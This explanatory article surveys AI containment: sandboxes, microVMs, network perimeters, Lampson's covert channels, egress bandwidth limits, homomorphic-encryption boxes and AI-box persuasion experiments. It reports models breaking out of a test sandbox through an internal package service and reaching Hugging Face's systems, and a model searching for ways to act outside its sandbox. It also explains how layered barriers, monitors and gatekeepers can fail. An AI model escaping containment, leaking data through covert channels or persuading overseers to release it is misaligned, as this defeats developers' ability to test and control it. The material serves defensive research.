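# Containing AI systems: isolation, sandboxes, simulated environments and the law

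## What containment of an AI system means and why developers use it

Containment of an AI system means running the system so that it can reach and affect only what its developers allow, whatever it tries to do. Older writing calls this boxing or confinement, and *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) uses all three terms for the same thing. Containment differs from alignment, which is the work of getting a system to pursue what its developers intend. For example, an aligned system would leave a company's servers alone even if it had the password, while containment would mean not giving the system the password.

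Developers mostly contain systems that they cannot yet vouch for. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, an October 2026 announcement by ChatGPT's developer, OpenAI, explains that a model in development may not have finished its safety and alignment training. According to *Rogue AI threat*, a report on the announcement by the Indian news agency IANS, OpenAI draws a boundary around the resources that an agent may use. An agent is an AI model that acts in steps through tools such as a browser or a command line. The company then builds the surrounding infrastructure so that the boundary holds even through long and skilful attempts to breach it. Unlike most security software, which guards against outside attackers, a container has to withstand the program inside it.

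### Isolation, communication and simulation

A contained system could escape in two ways, according to *AI Boxing (Containment)*, an encyclopedia entry on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for safety researchers. The system could act on the world directly through its computer, or it could persuade a person to release it.

Developers isolate the computer to stop an AI system from acting directly on the outside world. They decide which files, tools and network connections the system gets, and block the rest. They usually do this with a sandbox, a restricted computing environment in which a program can use only what the developer has given it. OpenAI uses isolated virtual computers in the cloud for some of its training and tests. When a model issues a command to edit a slide presentation, for example, the virtual computer carries it out, and the virtual computer's restrictions determine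 whether the edit can change anything outside. The strictest form of isolation is an air gap, which means the computer has no network connection to the outside.

Developers restrict what an AI system can tell people because, however well they isolate the computer, someone reads the output and may have the authority to widen the system's access. They might rule out open-ended conversation or, in the extreme case, allow only yes-or-no answers.

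A developer can also place the system in a simulated world, so that its actions take effect only there. OpenAI's agents practise browsing in an "offline world" of stored web pages and never touch a live website, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. A system that has only ever encountered a simulation also has fewer clues about the people and machines around it, and developers might see any hostile plan there first. In practice developers combine these measures, because a simulated world has to run on an isolated computer. A regulatory sandbox, despite the name, is a legal scheme for supervised trials of new products, not a technical barrier.

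### The testing dilemma

Nobody can reliably predict a new model's behaviour from its design. Developers train large models by adjusting billions of numbers until the results improve, and they learn what they have made mainly by running it. In *The AGI Containment Problem*, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system with roughly human ability across most intellectual tasks, will need testing as well as good design, as experience with software shows. They add that the first AGI might emerge unexpectedly from a design meant for narrower tasks, in which case developers would start running it without the necessary precautions.

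Testing an AI system requires running it, which gives it a chance to act. If the system can find security flaws that no human has found, and its goals favour using them, it may cause harm during the test. Babcock and colleagues write that "the tests that would reveal whether testing is safe are not necessarily safe themselves".

Before an AI system's first run, nobody can show that it is harmless. With containment, the developer instead has to show that the container is secure. This may be possible because people designed the container, and others can inspect, attack and repair it before the system goes inside. But the protection is only as good as the container, and the developer does not know how capable the system will turn out to be. Babcock and colleagues therefore require a container to stay secure even around a system significantly more intelligent than a human, which is a demanding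 standard for software.

Developers can also ease the dilemma by testing in stages. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company was holding back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training in which a model tries tasks and earns rewards for results) while it studied smaller runs. A month later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any such run on a frontier model. Testing in stages works to the extent that small runs predict large ones. They may not, because, according to OpenAI, complex new behaviour emerges at each level of capability, which makes a rigorous safety argument harder to give for an AI model than for an aircraft or a nuclear plant.

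The difficulty of predicting failures also prompted an open letter from scientists that autumn. Its 499 signatories, including the deep-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called on organisations to keep models capable of cyberattacks off the internet by default. For any model that stays connected, they want developers to weigh each permission against how hard it is to foresee a failure, according to InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026), a Greek news report on the letter.

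The same reasoning applies to products as to the laboratory. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) divides the risk of a deployment into the likelihood of a failure and the damage that a failure could do. Training lowers the likelihood, by an amount that developers can only estimate. Containment limits the damage, and if the barrier holds, that limit does not depend on the model's intentions. But the limit has been rising. Anthropic now routinely gives Claude, its AI model, enough access to take down one of the company's internal services, which it would have rejected outright a year earlier. The change has made its developers more productive, and gains like this create pressure to loosen any containment.

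### How a harmless goal could lead to an escape

Containment matters largely because even a system that isn't malicious may have reason to escape, as Babcock and colleagues argue using a deliberately trivial goal. They imagine an AGI that plays the video game *Super Mario Brothers* and whose only objective is a high score.

An AI system playing a video game for the highest possible score starts by running and jumping, then explores everything else the game allows, including programming errors. To the system, these bugs are part of the world it acts in, and some of them raise the score. Human players have already used such bugs to skip levels and even to run their own code inside the game. A system that could do the same could set its score directly to 2,147,483,647 (2³¹ − 1), the largest number that fits in the game's four-byte score field.

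The system might stop there. But suppose the software between the game and the system converts the score into a larger number format, as one real research platform for Atari games does. A system that can run code on the machine hosting the simulated console may then be able to reach a much higher score. If it finds a flaw that allows this, it has broken out of two restricted environments, and its score has grown by many orders of magnitude each time. It is now running on a server and, depending on how that server is configured, might discover the internet, which has vast computing resources and many other games of Mario with low scores it could raise.

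When more access gives a higher score, a system that is good enough at maximising its score will acquire access, even if it is not hostile and has no wish for freedom. Babcock and colleagues generalise the point to systems that know they are being tested. A wide range of goals would give such a system reason to continue existing and to pass the test, even if it lacks the property being tested for. It would also have reason to take control of the test environment and to influence the world outside it, for instance by copying itself to other computers. It would therefore have reason to look for security flaws that could help it do any of these things.

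It is an open question how wide the range of goals is. The 2017 guidelines rely on the "basic AI drives" thesis that almost any goal produces subgoals such as self-preservation and acquiring resources. The 2016 paper acknowledges that some motivational systems would not behave this way, and Babcock and colleagues say in 2017 that even if the thesis is false, it gives an upper bound on how hard containment could be. An upper bound is a fair basis for designing containment but a poor one for estimating how often systems will try to escape.

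For a decade, the Mario story was only a thought experiment. Then, in July 2026, OpenAI said that its earlier models had stopped and returned to the user when they ran into the limits of a sandbox, while a newer, more persistent model often kept trying and sometimes looked for ways to act outside it. This supports the narrow part of the argument, that persistence at a task can turn into a search for access, but it isn't evidence for or against self-preservation.

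### Six requirements for a container

Babcock and colleagues define a container as an extension or modification of the software an AI system runs on that stops the system from breaking its developers' assumptions. They want tests in the container to be safe and the results to be accurate. Many of the requirements they list serve accuracy, which people tend to overlook when they discuss AI systems escaping.

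1. The container blocks unintended channels, in and out. This prevents contact with anything the developers did not plan for. The internet is the obvious case, but the authors also name radio interference from the hardware, deleted files that remain readable on a disk, and information that one test leaves behind for the next.
2. It protects logs and debugging information, which prevents a false record. A programmer who inspects the system's state should see the computation that is really running, and not a picture that the system has arranged.
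3. It supports reliable tripwires, automatic checks that halt the run or alert the developers when the system misbehaves or strays where it should not be. These prevent a partial breach from going unnoticed. The system must be unable to remove them or to study them in detail.
4. It makes runs reproducible: the same inputs give the same result, and all randomness comes from a known starting number. This prevents a strange episode from ending as an anecdote that nobody can examine again.
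5. It allows a secure reset of the hardware after each test, which prevents any trace of the system from surviving in the machine. In particular the system must never be able to rewrite firmware, the low-level software built into devices.
6. It isolates tests from one another, so that experiments on shared hardware cannot pass information between them.

An air gap covers only part of the first item. It removes many channels but does not protect the test data or the hardware. In 2016 no available software met all six requirements, so the authors proposed layering existing tools so that a single flaw would not be enough for an escape. Security engineers call this defence in depth. In their design, a system can attack an outer layer only after breaking the inner ones, and the detectors are far enough out that the system has trouble finding them.

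The list contains little about persuasion, which Babcock and colleagues treat as a matter of policy. In their account, the container lets developers control who may talk to the system and how, but the developers must decide what to permit.

### Light, medium and heavy containment

Each of these measures imposes some burden, and in 2016 the three authors sorted containment by how large that burden is. The examples below come mostly from their 2017 guidelines. The most familiar is a virtual machine, a simulated computer that has its own operating system and runs on a real computer.

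| Grade | Cost to the developer | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Small, like adopting a software library | Virtual machines, network firewalls, software sandboxes |
| Medium | Noticeable loss of performance or ease of development | Stopping the system from accumulating knowledge of its researchers between runs; live outside supervision, with drills; specialised hardware; contact with a virtual environment only |
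| Heavy | Severe loss of performance, ease of development or usefulness | A few yes-or-no answers in shuffled order; running the whole system in encrypted form; a data centre in a very inaccessible place |

Heavy containment makes a system safer but less useful. A system that can answer only a handful of yes-or-no questions has almost no means of persuading anyone, but it is hardly worth building for most purposes. Babcock and colleagues expected researchers who thought AGI was far off to accept only simple and convenient containment, while those who knew they were close would probably tolerate modest drawbacks. In a race between developers, they expected nobody to adopt heavy containment, because whoever did would fall behind. The choice of containment grade therefore depends on what developers believe about their system before they have tested it, so the testing dilemma returns when they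 decide how much to spend on containment.

The 2017 guidelines also change the definition of heavy containment to containment that developers have strong theoretical reason to think nothing can circumvent. More expensive containment does not always provide more assurance. A data centre in a remote place is expensive, for example, but its remoteness does not show that its software is secure.

Light containment now looks less adequate than it did then. In *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, Schneier (2026) reports a tester's conclusion that an off-the-shelf virtual machine is no longer enough to hold an agent with strong hacking skills. The forecast about costs has held up better. OpenAI says that its stronger isolation brought great expense and delays to its frontier research. It accepted both while competing with other developers, much as the authors expected of people who understood what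 they were dealing with, but only after an escape.

### What containment is for

The case against relying on containment predates most of the work on building it. Eric Drexler, a theorist of nanotechnology, had argued that people could hold superhuman machines under rules or in physical confinement, examine their results and use them safely. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993), a mathematician and science-fiction writer, replied that confinement is "intrinsically impractical". He asks the reader to imagine being locked in a house with a narrow data connection to masters who think a million times more slowly, so that a year for the prisoner is about 32 seconds for them. Given a few years of its own time, the prisoner could surely devise "helpful advice" that happened to bring about its release. A mind that was better in kind as well as faster would presumably be even harder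 to hold.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher and one of the best-known pessimists about the technology, sees the weakness of containment in the gatekeeper, the person who decides whether a contained system gets more access. However secure the system is, that person can still be persuaded. Yudkowsky played the AI in the role-played AI-box experiments and talked some gatekeepers into letting it out. According to The Spectator's summary, his 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a new superintelligence would probably need human help at first and might have to manipulate people to get it.

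Both arguments assume that the system can send rich messages to people who may act on them. A developer can remove that ability. Yampolskiy had already proposed channels so narrow that even a superintelligent system could not trick its operator, and the 2017 guidelines describe this as encouraging progress. But restricting the channel makes the system less useful, and on this point a second argument of Vinge's seems to me harder to answer than his argument about the house.

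Vinge wrote that rules strict enough to be safe would produce a machine clearly inferior to an unrestricted one, and that human competition would then favour the dangerous version. Strict containment would likewise make a system clearly inferior to an uncontained one, and competition would favour the uncontained system.

Babcock and colleagues agree with Vinge that containment is "not a long-term solution". They want it as a temporary aid while developers test systems with two properties that are more durable. The first is value learning, in which a system learns what humans value and furthers it. The second is corrigibility, which means that a system helps its creators find and fix its faults, or at least does not resist them. A system with both would not need a container. The best reason to use one in the meantime is that, judging by all experience with software, developers are very unlikely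 to get either property right the first time, and a container lets them survive the first attempt. It also protects other safeguards, since a system with full control of its hardware could remove its tripwires. On this view, developers need a container only during development and testing, but during that time it may have to withstand a system smarter than any human. Babcock and colleagues left it to later research to determine how capable a system a given container can hold.

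OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) treats containment as one layer of protection alongside others such as monitoring and alignment. The company says it should not rely on sandboxing alone, after its models escaped a test in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The best reason for using several layers is that they are less likely to all fail at once. If two safeguards each fail once in a hundred times, and their failures are unrelated, both fail together once in ten thousand times. A capable system can make joint failure more likely than that, because the skill that defeats a sandbox may also help to defeat a monitor.

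OpenAI relies most on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when a model's alignment is least certain. Once employees and then customers use the model for real work, it needs wider access, so OpenAI has to rely more on alignment and other controls. Under this plan, containment loosens as a model moves towards release, and the model's conduct depends most on its alignment when its access is widest. Much of the evidence for that alignment comes from tests run under containment.

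## Isolating the computer and its network

Suppose a developer testing an agent asks it to draw a chart from a file of sales figures. The agent writes a short program and runs it with one command. The program has to open the file, use some memory and processor time, download a charting library and save a picture. A series of barriers is needed to allow these actions and little else. The command meets them in turn as its effects spread from the program to the machine, then to the company's network and the internet.

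### One command on its way out

On an ordinary computer, the command starts a new process (a running program) under a user's account. The program can use the disk or the network only through the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls the hardware. Each request to the kernel is called a system call. The kernel checks the account's permissions, so it opens the sales figures but refuses access to another user's email. These checks barely slow the program. But the program interacts directly with the kernel, which contains millions of lines of code, and a program that exploits a serious kernel flaw can give itself any permission.

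The Stack, a technology news site, reported in July 2026 on a talk in which OpenAI engineer Abhishek Bhardwaj described the stronger options. One is the software container, a specific technology much narrower than the "container" of Babcock and colleagues. The operating system hides other processes, files and networks from the program inside, so the chart program can access the sales figures and little else. It also limits the memory and processor time the program can use. Software containers start quickly and barely slow a program down, but all those on a machine share its kernel, so one successful attack on the kernel can expose the whole machine.

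Developers can protect a shared kernel by limiting the system calls that programs can make to it. Linux offers several hundred, and drawing a chart takes only a fraction of them. A filter called seccomp can block the others, so programs can't use them to exploit any flaws in the kernel code that handles them. Its strictest mode allows just four calls, enough for little more than reading, writing and stopping. Developers have to work out which calls their software needs and fix whatever breaks when the list is too short. gVisor, an open-source tool from Google, intercepts many of the calls and handles them itself, so fewer reach the real kernel. An attacker may then have to break gVisor and then the kernel. gVisor slows programs down, especially those that make many calls.

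A virtual machine gives the program its own kernel. If the chart program takes over that kernel, it controls a simulated computer and still has to break out of the simulation. The virtual machine shares the host's physical processor and memory. It also shares the virtualisation software, which includes the simulated disks and network cards and the hypervisor that divides the hardware among virtual machines. A full virtual machine imitates an entire computer, including devices the program will never use. It needs memory for a second operating system and can be slow to start. A microVM keeps only the few devices the work requires, so it starts faster and has less code to attack. OpenAI chose microVMs. Bhardwaj argued that they were clearly better than software containers and gVisor, though they make escape harder rather than impossible.

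Nobody can say exactly how much harder virtualisation and sandboxing make it for an AI to escape. For their 2017 guidelines, Babcock and colleagues searched a public database of software vulnerabilities and found that every major virtualisation and sandboxing product they looked at had had critical flaws in the previous two years. Researchers were still finding flaws fast enough to suggest that many more remained. Babcock and colleagues thought people could probably find and fix all the flaws that a human could easily spot, but they saw no reason to expect the repaired software to withstand something smarter than a human.

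The chart program's request for its library leaves the virtual machine through a simulated network card and reaches the network perimeter, which consists of the firewalls and cloud settings that control which machines may connect to which. A perimeter can block all outside traffic, allow a short list of addresses, or direct requests for software to an internal store. It can keep a program off the internet even if the program has escaped its virtual machine. Machines inside the perimeter may still be able to reach one another, and they share any services the developer runs there. OpenAI now combines sandboxes and virtual machines with perimeters that cut the whole training cluster off from the internet.

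A strict perimeter slows researchers down and makes their work less convenient. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026), a Greek news report, cites an anonymous OpenAI security engineer who was tired of people telling the company to simply unplug its models. The engineer said that training needs many resources and tools, and that thousands of researchers build, modify and test the environments.

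With an air gap, no software flaw can open a path to the internet. But people still carry data in and out, and the machines still draw power and give off heat and radio noise. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that separating AI data centres from the internet would in effect mean moving research teams into them, in Iowa or elsewhere. He doubted that the safety benefit would justify the burden for a company that did it alone. More than one company has taken the smaller step of restricting internet access. According to InfoCom, Anthropic began restricting its newest models' access two weeks before OpenAI announced its own change.

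A less drastic option is a hardware data diode, a device that physically lets data pass in only one direction. Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of the security company LangGuard AI, told The Stack that putting sandboxes behind one is standard practice in high-security tests. With a diode pointing inward, the charting library could reach the test machine, but nothing could return by the same route. The developer still needs the test results, so they have to leave by another route, which needs its own protection.

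### Why several layers can fail together

How much protection several layers give depends heavily on whether they fail independently. Suppose, for illustration, that a test runs behind three layers, each of which fails in 5% of runs, and that the failures are unrelated. The probability that all three fail together is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125, or one run in 8,000.

A 1% chance of a fault that opens all three layers at once would raise the total risk to 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.000125, which is about 1%, or roughly 80 times as high. Nearly all of that risk comes from the common fault, so adding a fourth independent layer would barely reduce it, while halving the chance of the common fault would almost halve it. Developers do not know their actual percentages, but the same reasoning applies whenever a common fault is more likely than several separate failures at once.

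Shared services create such faults. For example, every sandbox needs to reach the package store, which supplies software libraries, and the store needs to reach the internet to fetch new ones. The developer therefore makes an opening for the store in each barrier, and a flaw in it can defeat them all. This is broadly what happened in July 2026, about two weeks after Bhardwaj's talk. According to The Stack, OpenAI's models got out through a previously unknown flaw in an internal package service that the company had deliberately let them use. OpenAI had spent much effort on the design of the sandboxes, and that design was not at fault.

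Logging has a similar weakness. Every sandbox sends records to the logging service, so that service processes text from untrusted programs. It may also be connected to many parts of the company. If a contained system took over the service, the developers could lose their record of events when they needed it.

After the escape, OpenAI removed potentially vulnerable shared services and reduced the standing privileges of those that remained. It designed its new network controls so that compromising one workload or supporting service would not by itself give access to the internet or another internal network. It now requires strong isolation for software that a model's output could compromise. These changes reduce the 1% in the calculation, whereas a better virtual machine would reduce one of the 5% figures.

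Keirstead went further, calling the live package service entirely unnecessary because the agent could ask a person or another agent outside the sandbox to put the library in a read-only folder. That would close the path, but researchers would have to wait for each new library, and someone would have to decide whether it was safe.

Layers can also fail together because they are too similar. If one virtual machine runs inside another from the same supplier, both probably have the same bugs. Babcock and colleagues therefore recommend dissimilar barriers.

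### Lampson's confinement problem

Information can also leave a contained system when every barrier is working. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer can run someone else's program on confidential data without the program passing that data to its owner. For example, a company might rent a payroll program and worry that it will report everyone's salary. The company can spot a miscalculation from the wrong figures, but a leak will usually leave no sign. A developer testing an AI system is in the same position as the customer. The system could leak information to an outside accomplice or to another AI agent with wider access. OpenAI checks for leaks to other agents by having its models try to contact agents they should be isolated from.

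Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three kinds:

- **Storage channels** are places that the confined program can write to and another program can read, such as a temporary file.
- **Legitimate channels** are outputs that the program is supposed to produce. Lampson's example is the bill for its services, in which it could encode a few bits of data.
- **Covert channels** are things that nobody meant to carry information. A program can make a computer busier or less busy, for instance, and another program on the same machine can notice the difference.

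Security researchers have since divided the channels somewhat differently. Shmatikov's lecture slides on Lampson's note, *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, add power consumption to the examples of covert channels and describe timing channels, which carry information through the timing of events rather than their content.

The simplest rule that would prevent leaks is total isolation, under which a confined program may not call any other program. Lampson rejected it as impractical. Even reading a file or sharing the processor involves the supervisor, now called the kernel. Harmless-looking requests to the supervisor can carry information.

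Lampson replaced total isolation with a rule he called transitivity. If a confined program calls another program, the developer must either confine that program too or have good reason to trust it. The rule applies to OpenAI's package service, which the sandboxed agents could call. The service could reach the internet, so it was not confined, and the agents' isolation depended on its being trustworthy. Lampson also warned that trustworthy supervisors are hard to write because some leak paths are so obscure, and he doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system.

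To close a covert channel, the supervisor has to control the program's visible effects on the machine. It might slow the program down or add pointless disk activity, so that an observer sees only what the customer has specified. Closing timing channels completely is harder, because each program would need a clock that depended only on its own activity. Lampson acknowledged that such measures might take a lot of computing resources. For customers who can accept some leakage, he suggested limiting the channel's capacity instead, which would take fewer resources.

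Channel capacity is the highest rate at which information can pass through a channel reliably. Suppose a program can make a machine busy or idle once a second, and an observer misreads the signal with probability *p* because other work also affects the load. The capacity in bits per second is:

C = 1 + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

If the observer misreads a quarter of the signals, the capacity is about 0.19 bits per second. A 256-bit secret, the length of a typical strong encryption key, would take about 23 minutes to leak. If the developer adds enough random activity to make the observer wrong 45% of the time, the capacity falls to about 0.007 bits per second, and the same key takes nearly ten hours. The capacity reaches zero only when the observer does no better than chance. Lampson likewise pointed out that, with the right encoding, a program can leak information through any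 effect it has on the system, however small.

### What bandwidth limits can do

Limiting the rate at which data leaves is also the idea behind one form of egress control, the rules and limits on outgoing data. It works best for model weights, because they are so large. The time a transfer takes is simply the amount of data divided by the rate:

| Data | At 1 megabyte a second | At 10 kilobytes a second | At 1 bit a second |
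|---|---|---|---|
| 1 terabyte of model weights | 11.6 days | About 3 years | About 250,000 years |
| 8 gigabytes of weights from a small model | 2.2 hours | 9.3 days | About 2,000 years |
| A 100-kilobyte program | 0.1 seconds | 10 seconds | 9.3 days |
| A 256-bit secret | Well under a second | Well under a second | About 4 minutes |

A limit of 10 kilobytes a second would make stealing a terabyte of weights very slow, giving the developer a long time to notice. It would do almost nothing to protect a password, and it would not stop a short message or a small piece of harmful software from getting out. Bandwidth limits therefore protect well against a system copying itself elsewhere, but do little about most other things it might do through an open connection. They also protect small models less well than large ones.

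Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* (May 2025) describes "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which restrict the flow of data out of the secure environments that hold its model weights. ASL-3 is the third safety level in Anthropic's own policy, and the company applied it to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution. Its security systems can block outgoing traffic that looks unusual. Anthropic did not announce a specific rate limit, but it expected the limits eventually to be so low that even a thief who had broken into much of the rest of its systems would find it very difficult to remove the weights before someone noticed.

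In its longer report on the safeguards, Anthropic describes bandwidth limits as more experimental than most of its other controls. Many of those follow established practice, such as requiring a second person to approve any employee's access to the weights. To set the limits, the company had to learn how data was leaving its systems. It says it might eventually have to keep weights on air-gapped networks, and that bandwidth limits are a step in that direction.

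Anthropic designed these controls to guard against human thieves such as criminal groups and corporate spies, and its ASL-3 standard does not cover nation-state attackers or sophisticated insiders. But a cap on outgoing data applies no matter who sends the data, so it would also slow a model that tried to copy its own weights.

The lowest cap a developer can set depends on what the computers are for. For example, a data centre that sends customers 10,000 answers a second, at 2 kilobytes each, has to allow 20 megabytes a second. At that rate, a terabyte could leave in about 14 hours. A training cluster doesn't serve customers, so its cap can be much lower, or even zero, as in OpenAI's frontier training.

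### Running an AI system under encryption

Most of these measures require the developer to find the channels before blocking them. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, suggested a way around this in *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (2010). The dangerous system would run entirely on encrypted data, so its visible activity would carry no usable information about what it was computing.

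The method relies on fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on encrypted data without decrypting it. In a toy version, suppose you want someone to add 3 and 5 without learning either number. You add a secret number to each, say 40 and 70, and send 43 and 75. The other person returns the sum, 118, and you subtract 110 to get 8. Fully homomorphic encryption uses much stronger disguises and supports multiplication as well as addition, which is enough to run any program. The cryptographer Craig Gentry had found the first such scheme shortly before Christiano wrote.

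Christiano's box works in four steps:

1. The developers encrypt the AI program and all the data it may use. They keep the secret key, which is needed to decrypt anything, well away from the computer.
2. The computer runs the encrypted program for a set time, and the result is also encrypted.
3. The developers delete the AI system. An automatic test, itself running under encryption, checks the result, and the developers decrypt a single bit that says whether it passed.
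4. If the result failed, they do nothing more. In Christiano's main example the result is a new AI program that the test has certified as safe. The developers run that program under encryption too, and decrypt only its output.

The box would protect against covert channels that nobody had thought of. If an observer could tell from the machine's heat, timing or radio noise that it was running a dangerous system and not a harmless program, the observer would have broken the encryption. This guarantee assumes that certain mathematical problems are hard and that the secret key stays secret. Christiano noted that a sufficiently powerful AI system might recover the key from stray signals from the computer that uses it.

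The practical objection to fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) has always been that it makes computing much slower and more expensive. *FHE Can't Save Us* (2024), an essay on the forum LessWrong, puts the slowdown at between 1,000 and 1,000,000 times. It argues that better hardware could not make encrypted training practical in time, because encryption increases both the amount of data and the number of operations. Even if breakthroughs cut the slowdown to ten times, a company using FHE would have to spend ten times as much on computing as its competitors. The essay also points out that whoever held the keys would control the system's release, which might concentrate power dangerously.

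Encrypted computation has since become much faster, at least for small models. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, September 2026) reported running Llama 3 8B, a language model with 8 billion weights, on an encrypted input of 128 tokens (roughly 100 words). This took 366.4 seconds on one Nvidia H100, a processor widely used for AI. Two months later, *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reported 94.5 seconds for the same model and input length on one H100, and 25.3 seconds on eight.

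Without encryption, an H100 should take about a hundredth of a second for the same job, judging by the size of the model and the speed of the chip. Encryption therefore still slows a single processor by a factor of around 10,000. Both results also cover only reading the input. To write a reply, a language model has to produce one token at a time, and each token requires another pass through the model.

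Christiano's box would also need more computing resources than these figures suggest. Both systems are meant to protect a user's privacy, so they encrypt the user's text but leave the model's weights readable. Fan and colleagues say that they do not protect the weights. Christiano wanted to encrypt the program, which for a language model includes the weights. Multiplying two encrypted numbers takes more computation than multiplying an encrypted number by an ordinary one, and encrypted weights would take up far more memory. Frontier models are also much larger than Llama 3 8B, and training one takes vastly more computation than running it once.

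Specialised chips may narrow the gap. Tom's Hardware's *Intel's Heracles chip computes fully encrypted data without decrypting it* reports that an Intel chip demonstrated in early 2026 was 1,074 to 5,547 times faster at encrypted arithmetic than a 24-core server processor. The chip would cancel less of the slowdown for AI developers than those figures suggest, because they use graphics processors, which are already much faster than general-purpose processors at both ordinary and encrypted AI work. For now, a developer could plausibly put short questions to a small model in a box of this kind, but training a frontier model in one remains out of reach.

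*A Solution to Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (2026), also on LessWrong, recommends secure multi-party computation instead of homomorphic encryption. Several parties each hold a share of the data that is meaningless on its own, and they compute on the shares together. For example, to share a secret number among three people, you can draw a line that crosses the vertical axis at that number and give each person a different point on the line. Any two of them can find the number by combining their points, but one point alone gives no information about it. The parties can run any program by adding and multiplying their shares, without learning what the program does.

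The author demonstrated the method on the Game of Life, a simple grid-based simulation, which ran about three times slower than normal. The protection does not depend on unproved assumptions about hard mathematical problems, but it fails if two of the three parties pool their shares. The Game of Life is also far simpler than a language model. Fan and colleagues identify heavy communication between the parties as a main source of overhead in such methods. *FHE Can't Save Us* estimates that adding multi-party computation to homomorphic encryption would slow it by a further factor of 100 or more.

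However fast these methods become, someone eventually has to decrypt an answer, and Christiano considered this the main weakness of the box. In his example, the test would have to certify that a new AI program is safe. One commenter replied that the known ideas for such proofs would not work on a finished program from a hostile superintelligence. Christiano answered that checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, but he accepted that even defining "safe" might be extremely difficult.

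The case for the box is stronger for narrower questions. If a mathematical problem has exactly one correct answer and a computer can check it, the AI system can only give that answer or fail. If there are several correct answers, the system can choose among them, which Christiano acknowledged gives it some influence over the people who read the result.

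## Limiting what a contained system can tell people

Even a perfectly isolated AI system can affect the outside world through the people who read its answers. They may run a program it has written or fund a project it recommends, and they decide how much access it gets. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, assume perfect isolation and find that the main problem remains, since even answers that look harmless could later lead to the system's release. Developers can limit how much the system can tell people, or design its rewards so that it gains nothing by influencing anyone. How well either approach works depends partly on how persuasive a machine can be.

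### The AI-box experiments

Yudkowsky began the AI-box experiments in 2002 to settle an argument with people who said they could refuse to release a boxed AI, whatever it told them. He replied that a mind far above the human level would make them want to release it, and proposed a game in which he would play the AI and the doubter would play the gatekeeper. They would talk by private text chat for at least two hours, and he would pay $10 if the gatekeeper kept the AI in. Nathan Russell played the first game in March 2002 and David McFadzean played the second in July, with $20 at stake, and both let the AI out.

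Yudkowsky then wrote down rules for future games. The AI player may not offer money or make threats outside the game, and wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly and voluntarily releases the AI. The gatekeeper has to keep talking for the agreed time but may refuse to release the AI for any reason or none, and may drop out of character. If the gatekeeper tests something the AI has offered, such as a cure for cancer, the AI player decides how the test turns out. Neither player may reveal what they said.

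Three more games followed, for stakes of up to $5,000. Yudkowsky won the first, lost the next two and then stopped, with three wins in five games overall, according to the wiki article *AI-box experiment*. Justin Corwin played the AI in 26 games with no time limit and persuaded many but not all of his gatekeepers, according to the Alignment Forum entry on boxing. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, a later player, Tuxedage, reported two wins after playing once on each side and proposed changes to Yudkowsky's rules.

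Yudkowsky kept the conversations secret so that nobody could read the winning argument and decide that it would not have worked on them. But secrecy prevents anyone from checking why the gatekeepers gave in. They may have heard an argument that would persuade a trained guard, or been curious about how the story would end. Yudkowsky's gatekeepers had also approached him, while Corwin chose his own, so the players were not a random sample.

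A real gatekeeper would risk far more than $10, which would make release less likely than in the role-play. But a real system might have a real cure to offer and could be much more persuasive than Yudkowsky, which would make release more likely. The rules of the role-play give one gatekeeper sole power over the release, whereas a developer could require several people to agree. Yudkowsky suggested that others try this variant. The games refute the claim that nobody would ever give in, but they provide no usable estimate of how often people would. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

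### How far language models change people's minds

Survey experiments measure a milder kind of persuasion in far more people. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults chat with language models that argued for one side of a political issue. The experiments covered 19 models and 707 issues. Participants rated their agreement with the model's position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average.

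The models moved opinion by an average of 9.4 points compared with a control group. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move it by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. A month after one of the experiments, 36% to 42% of the effect remained.

Two other experiments compared chatbots with human persuasion, with different results. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet against 30- to 60-second campaign advertisements. Across 5,267 people and three policies, the chatbot had no consistent advantage, and the advertisements did slightly better on one pooled measure. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested four models in an experiment that began in August 2025. The chatbots'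 average effect was 0.203 scale points, compared with 0.135 for human persuasion.

In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, models were most persuasive when instructed to supply facts and evidence. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points, while tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. Under the most persuasive settings, the models made 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, compared with an average of 5.6, and a larger share of them were wrong (29.7% against 16.0%). Restricting a contained system to a narrow channel, such as yes-or-no answers, would remove the method that worked best, because the system could not make large numbers of claims.

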